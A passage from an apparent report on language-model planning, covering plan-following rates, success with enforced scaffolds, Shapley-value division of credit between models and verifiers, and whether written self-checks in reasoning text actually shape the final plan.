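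The share of runs that carried out the declared steps in order ranged from 12 per cent, for one model on software bugs, to 68 per cent, for another on one of the website tests. Models followed longer plans less often. In the household simulation, they followed 37 to 50 per cent of plans with four or five steps, and 5 to 21 per cent of those with six or seven. These figures are rough, because the program that matched actions to steps agreed only modestly with human judges, who agreed only modestly with one another. It can also be sensible to skip a step that turns out to be unnecessary.

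The researchers then used scaffolds that enforce the plan's structure. The table shows how often DeepSeek-V4 succeeded on the household tasks.

| How the agent worked | Success |
|---|---|
| No written plan | 44% |
| Written plan that nothing enforced | 48% |
| Fixed plan, carried out without changes | 56% |
| One step at a time, revising the rest | 63% |
| Task split into subgoals and handed out | 84% |
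| Several plans tried in full, best result kept | 92% |
| Model chooses among the four enforced methods | 72% |

The 92 per cent overstates the value of enforcement, because that method gets several attempts at each task. The method with subgoals reached 96 per cent with three attempts. Its single-attempt score of 84 per cent is the fairer comparison with 48 per cent. On one set of website tasks, DeepSeek-V4 did as well with no written plan as with the best scaffold, so the benefit depends on the task.

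The step-by-step method succeeded more often, even though a language model acting as judge gave its plans and the unenforced plans the same average quality score, 2.84 out of 3. Better plans therefore don't explain the improvement. In Bratman's terms, the model supplied a recipe and the scaffold supplied the commitment to it. The 84 per cent reflects both the model and the code that made it keep to the plan.

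### Dividing the credit

Removing a component and measuring the loss seems the obvious way to measure its contribution, as researchers did when they took tree search away from game-playing programs. But this counts some of the success twice. Suppose a model finds a working plan on 10 per cent of independent tries. A verifier alone never succeeds, because it writes no plans. Together, with up to 20 tries, they fail only if all 20 fail, so their chance of success is

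$$1 - 0.9^{20} = 0.88.$$

The model and verifier together succeed 88 per cent of the time. Removing the model lowers that rate by 88 percentage points and removing the verifier lowers it by 78, so the two losses add up to 166 points, more than the pair's entire success rate.

The Shapley value, named after the economist Lloyd Shapley, avoids this. It adds the components one at a time, records how much each addition raises the success rate, and averages over all possible orders. If the model comes first, it adds 10 points and the verifier then adds 78. If the verifier comes first, it adds nothing and the model then adds 88. The averages are

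$$\text{model: } \tfrac{1}{2}(10 + 88) = 49, \qquad \text{verifier: } \tfrac{1}{2}(78 + 0) = 39.$$

If a guesser that is right once in 10,000 tries replaces the model, the pair succeeds 0.2 per cent of the time with the same verifier and 20 tries. Each component then gets about 0.1 points of credit, down from 39 for the verifier. This counts against giving the verifier all the credit, because a verifier helps only when some of the proposed plans are correct.

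The same calculation works on published results. In the GPT-4 rows below, the partner is a sound verifier that allows up to 25 tries. In the other two rows, it is the planning system of La Malfa and colleagues, which scores zero alone because a classical planner can't read a problem written in English.

| Model and task | Model alone | Together | Model's credit | Partner's credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
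| GPT-4, Game of 24 | 5 | 42 | 23.5 | 18.5 |
| GPT-4, Blocksworld | 40 | 72 | 56 | 16 |
| GPT-5.4, package delivery | 49 | 100 | 75 | 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, package delivery | 97 | 97.5 | 97 | 0.4 |

As models improve, the partner adds less. The GPT-4 rows also show why the worked example assumed independent tries. If GPT-4 had a 40 per cent chance on every Blocksworld problem, 25 tries would solve nearly all of them, but it solved only 72 per cent. It solves some problems often and others almost never, and repeated tries do little to help with the latter.

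We can use these numbers to answer practical questions, such as whether a better verifier or a better model would help more. They also show that neither the verifier nor the model does everything. But they depend on choices that we can't settle by experiment.

The credit each component receives depends on how the system is divided. The worked example counted the code that asks the model to try again as part of the verifier. If that code is treated as a third component, the model with either one of the others still succeeds 10 per cent of the time, because a verifier without retries only rejects bad plans, and retries without a verifier don't show which plan to keep. Averaging each component's contribution over the six orders in which they can be added gives the model 36 points, the verifier 26 and the retry code 26. The model receives 13 points fewer than it did under the two-part division,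 although the system is the same.

Credit also depends on the form of the problem. If the delivery problem were written in a planner's formal language, a classical planner could solve it alone. GPT-5.4's credit would then fall from 75 points to 25, and the planner's would rise from 25 to 75.

The split of credit can also depend on the measure. Suppose there are 10,000 possible plans, only one of which works, and the guesser picks one at random, with equal chances. The model writes the working plan one time in ten, so it narrows the field by a factor of 1,000, and the verifier narrows it by the remaining factor of ten. The model therefore accounts for three of the four factors of ten, or three quarters of the narrowing. Its share of the credit by Shapley value was 56 per cent, because that calculation uses success rates.

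All these calculations also start from a model that is already trained. If it was trained with a verifier, removing the verifier afterwards doesn't remove its effect on the model. Measuring that effect would require training a second model without the verifier and comparing the two.

### One planner or several parts

If planning requires search, as this report has defined it, no single component of the LLM-Modulo loop plans. The model generates candidates, the verifier evaluates them, and the scaffold uses those evaluations to accept or reject candidates. Only the whole loop does all three, and the systems reply to Searle supports crediting the loop with the planning. If planning only means producing a sequence of actions that reaches a given goal, the model plans whenever it does this alone, and the verifier never plans because it only evaluates candidates.

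A model that writes, checks and revises its own plan is harder to divide into parts. Stechly and colleagues used GPT-4 as guesser, verifier and critic, with separate prompts for guessing and checking. They could replace GPT-4's verdicts with those of a sound verifier without changing how it guessed, so it makes sense to treat the roles as separate parts even when one network fills all three. But separable roles don't show that there were several planners, since a person who drafts a route and then checks it against a map is still one planner.

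When a reasoning model proposes and checks a plan in one continuous text, the two steps may be separate only in the wording. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports that when Kambhampati's group replaced a model's correct intermediate text with wrong or irrelevant text, the model's performance on a formal reasoning task didn't suffer. It also reports a study in which 30 to 60 per cent of the written steps had minimal effect on open models' answers to mathematics questions. A sentence such as "wait, that step fails" may therefore not be a real check.

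Kambhampati now says that reasoning models do something between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching. He compares their intermediate text to mumbling to jog one's memory. He also says that one reason the best systems succeed is that ordinary software guides and checks their output. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI disagrees. He says that the company's model reasons as a person would and found its 2026 proof about unit distances without a proof-checking program. He also dismisses some of the earlier critical results as the product of a training quirk that newer models don't have. The proof is strong evidence that a model can do without an outside verifier while it works, but it doesn't show which parts of the intermediate text mattered.

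An experiment could test whether the written check affects the final plan. Suppose a model drafts *open, fetch, walk*, writes that opening will fail without the key, and changes the plan to *fetch, open, walk*. A researcher could edit the written verdict to say that opening will work, then let the model continue from there. If the model now keeps the faulty plan, and this happens across many such problems, the written check was determining the plan. If it corrects the plan anyway, either the checking happens elsewhere in the network or the model would have produced the right plan without any check.
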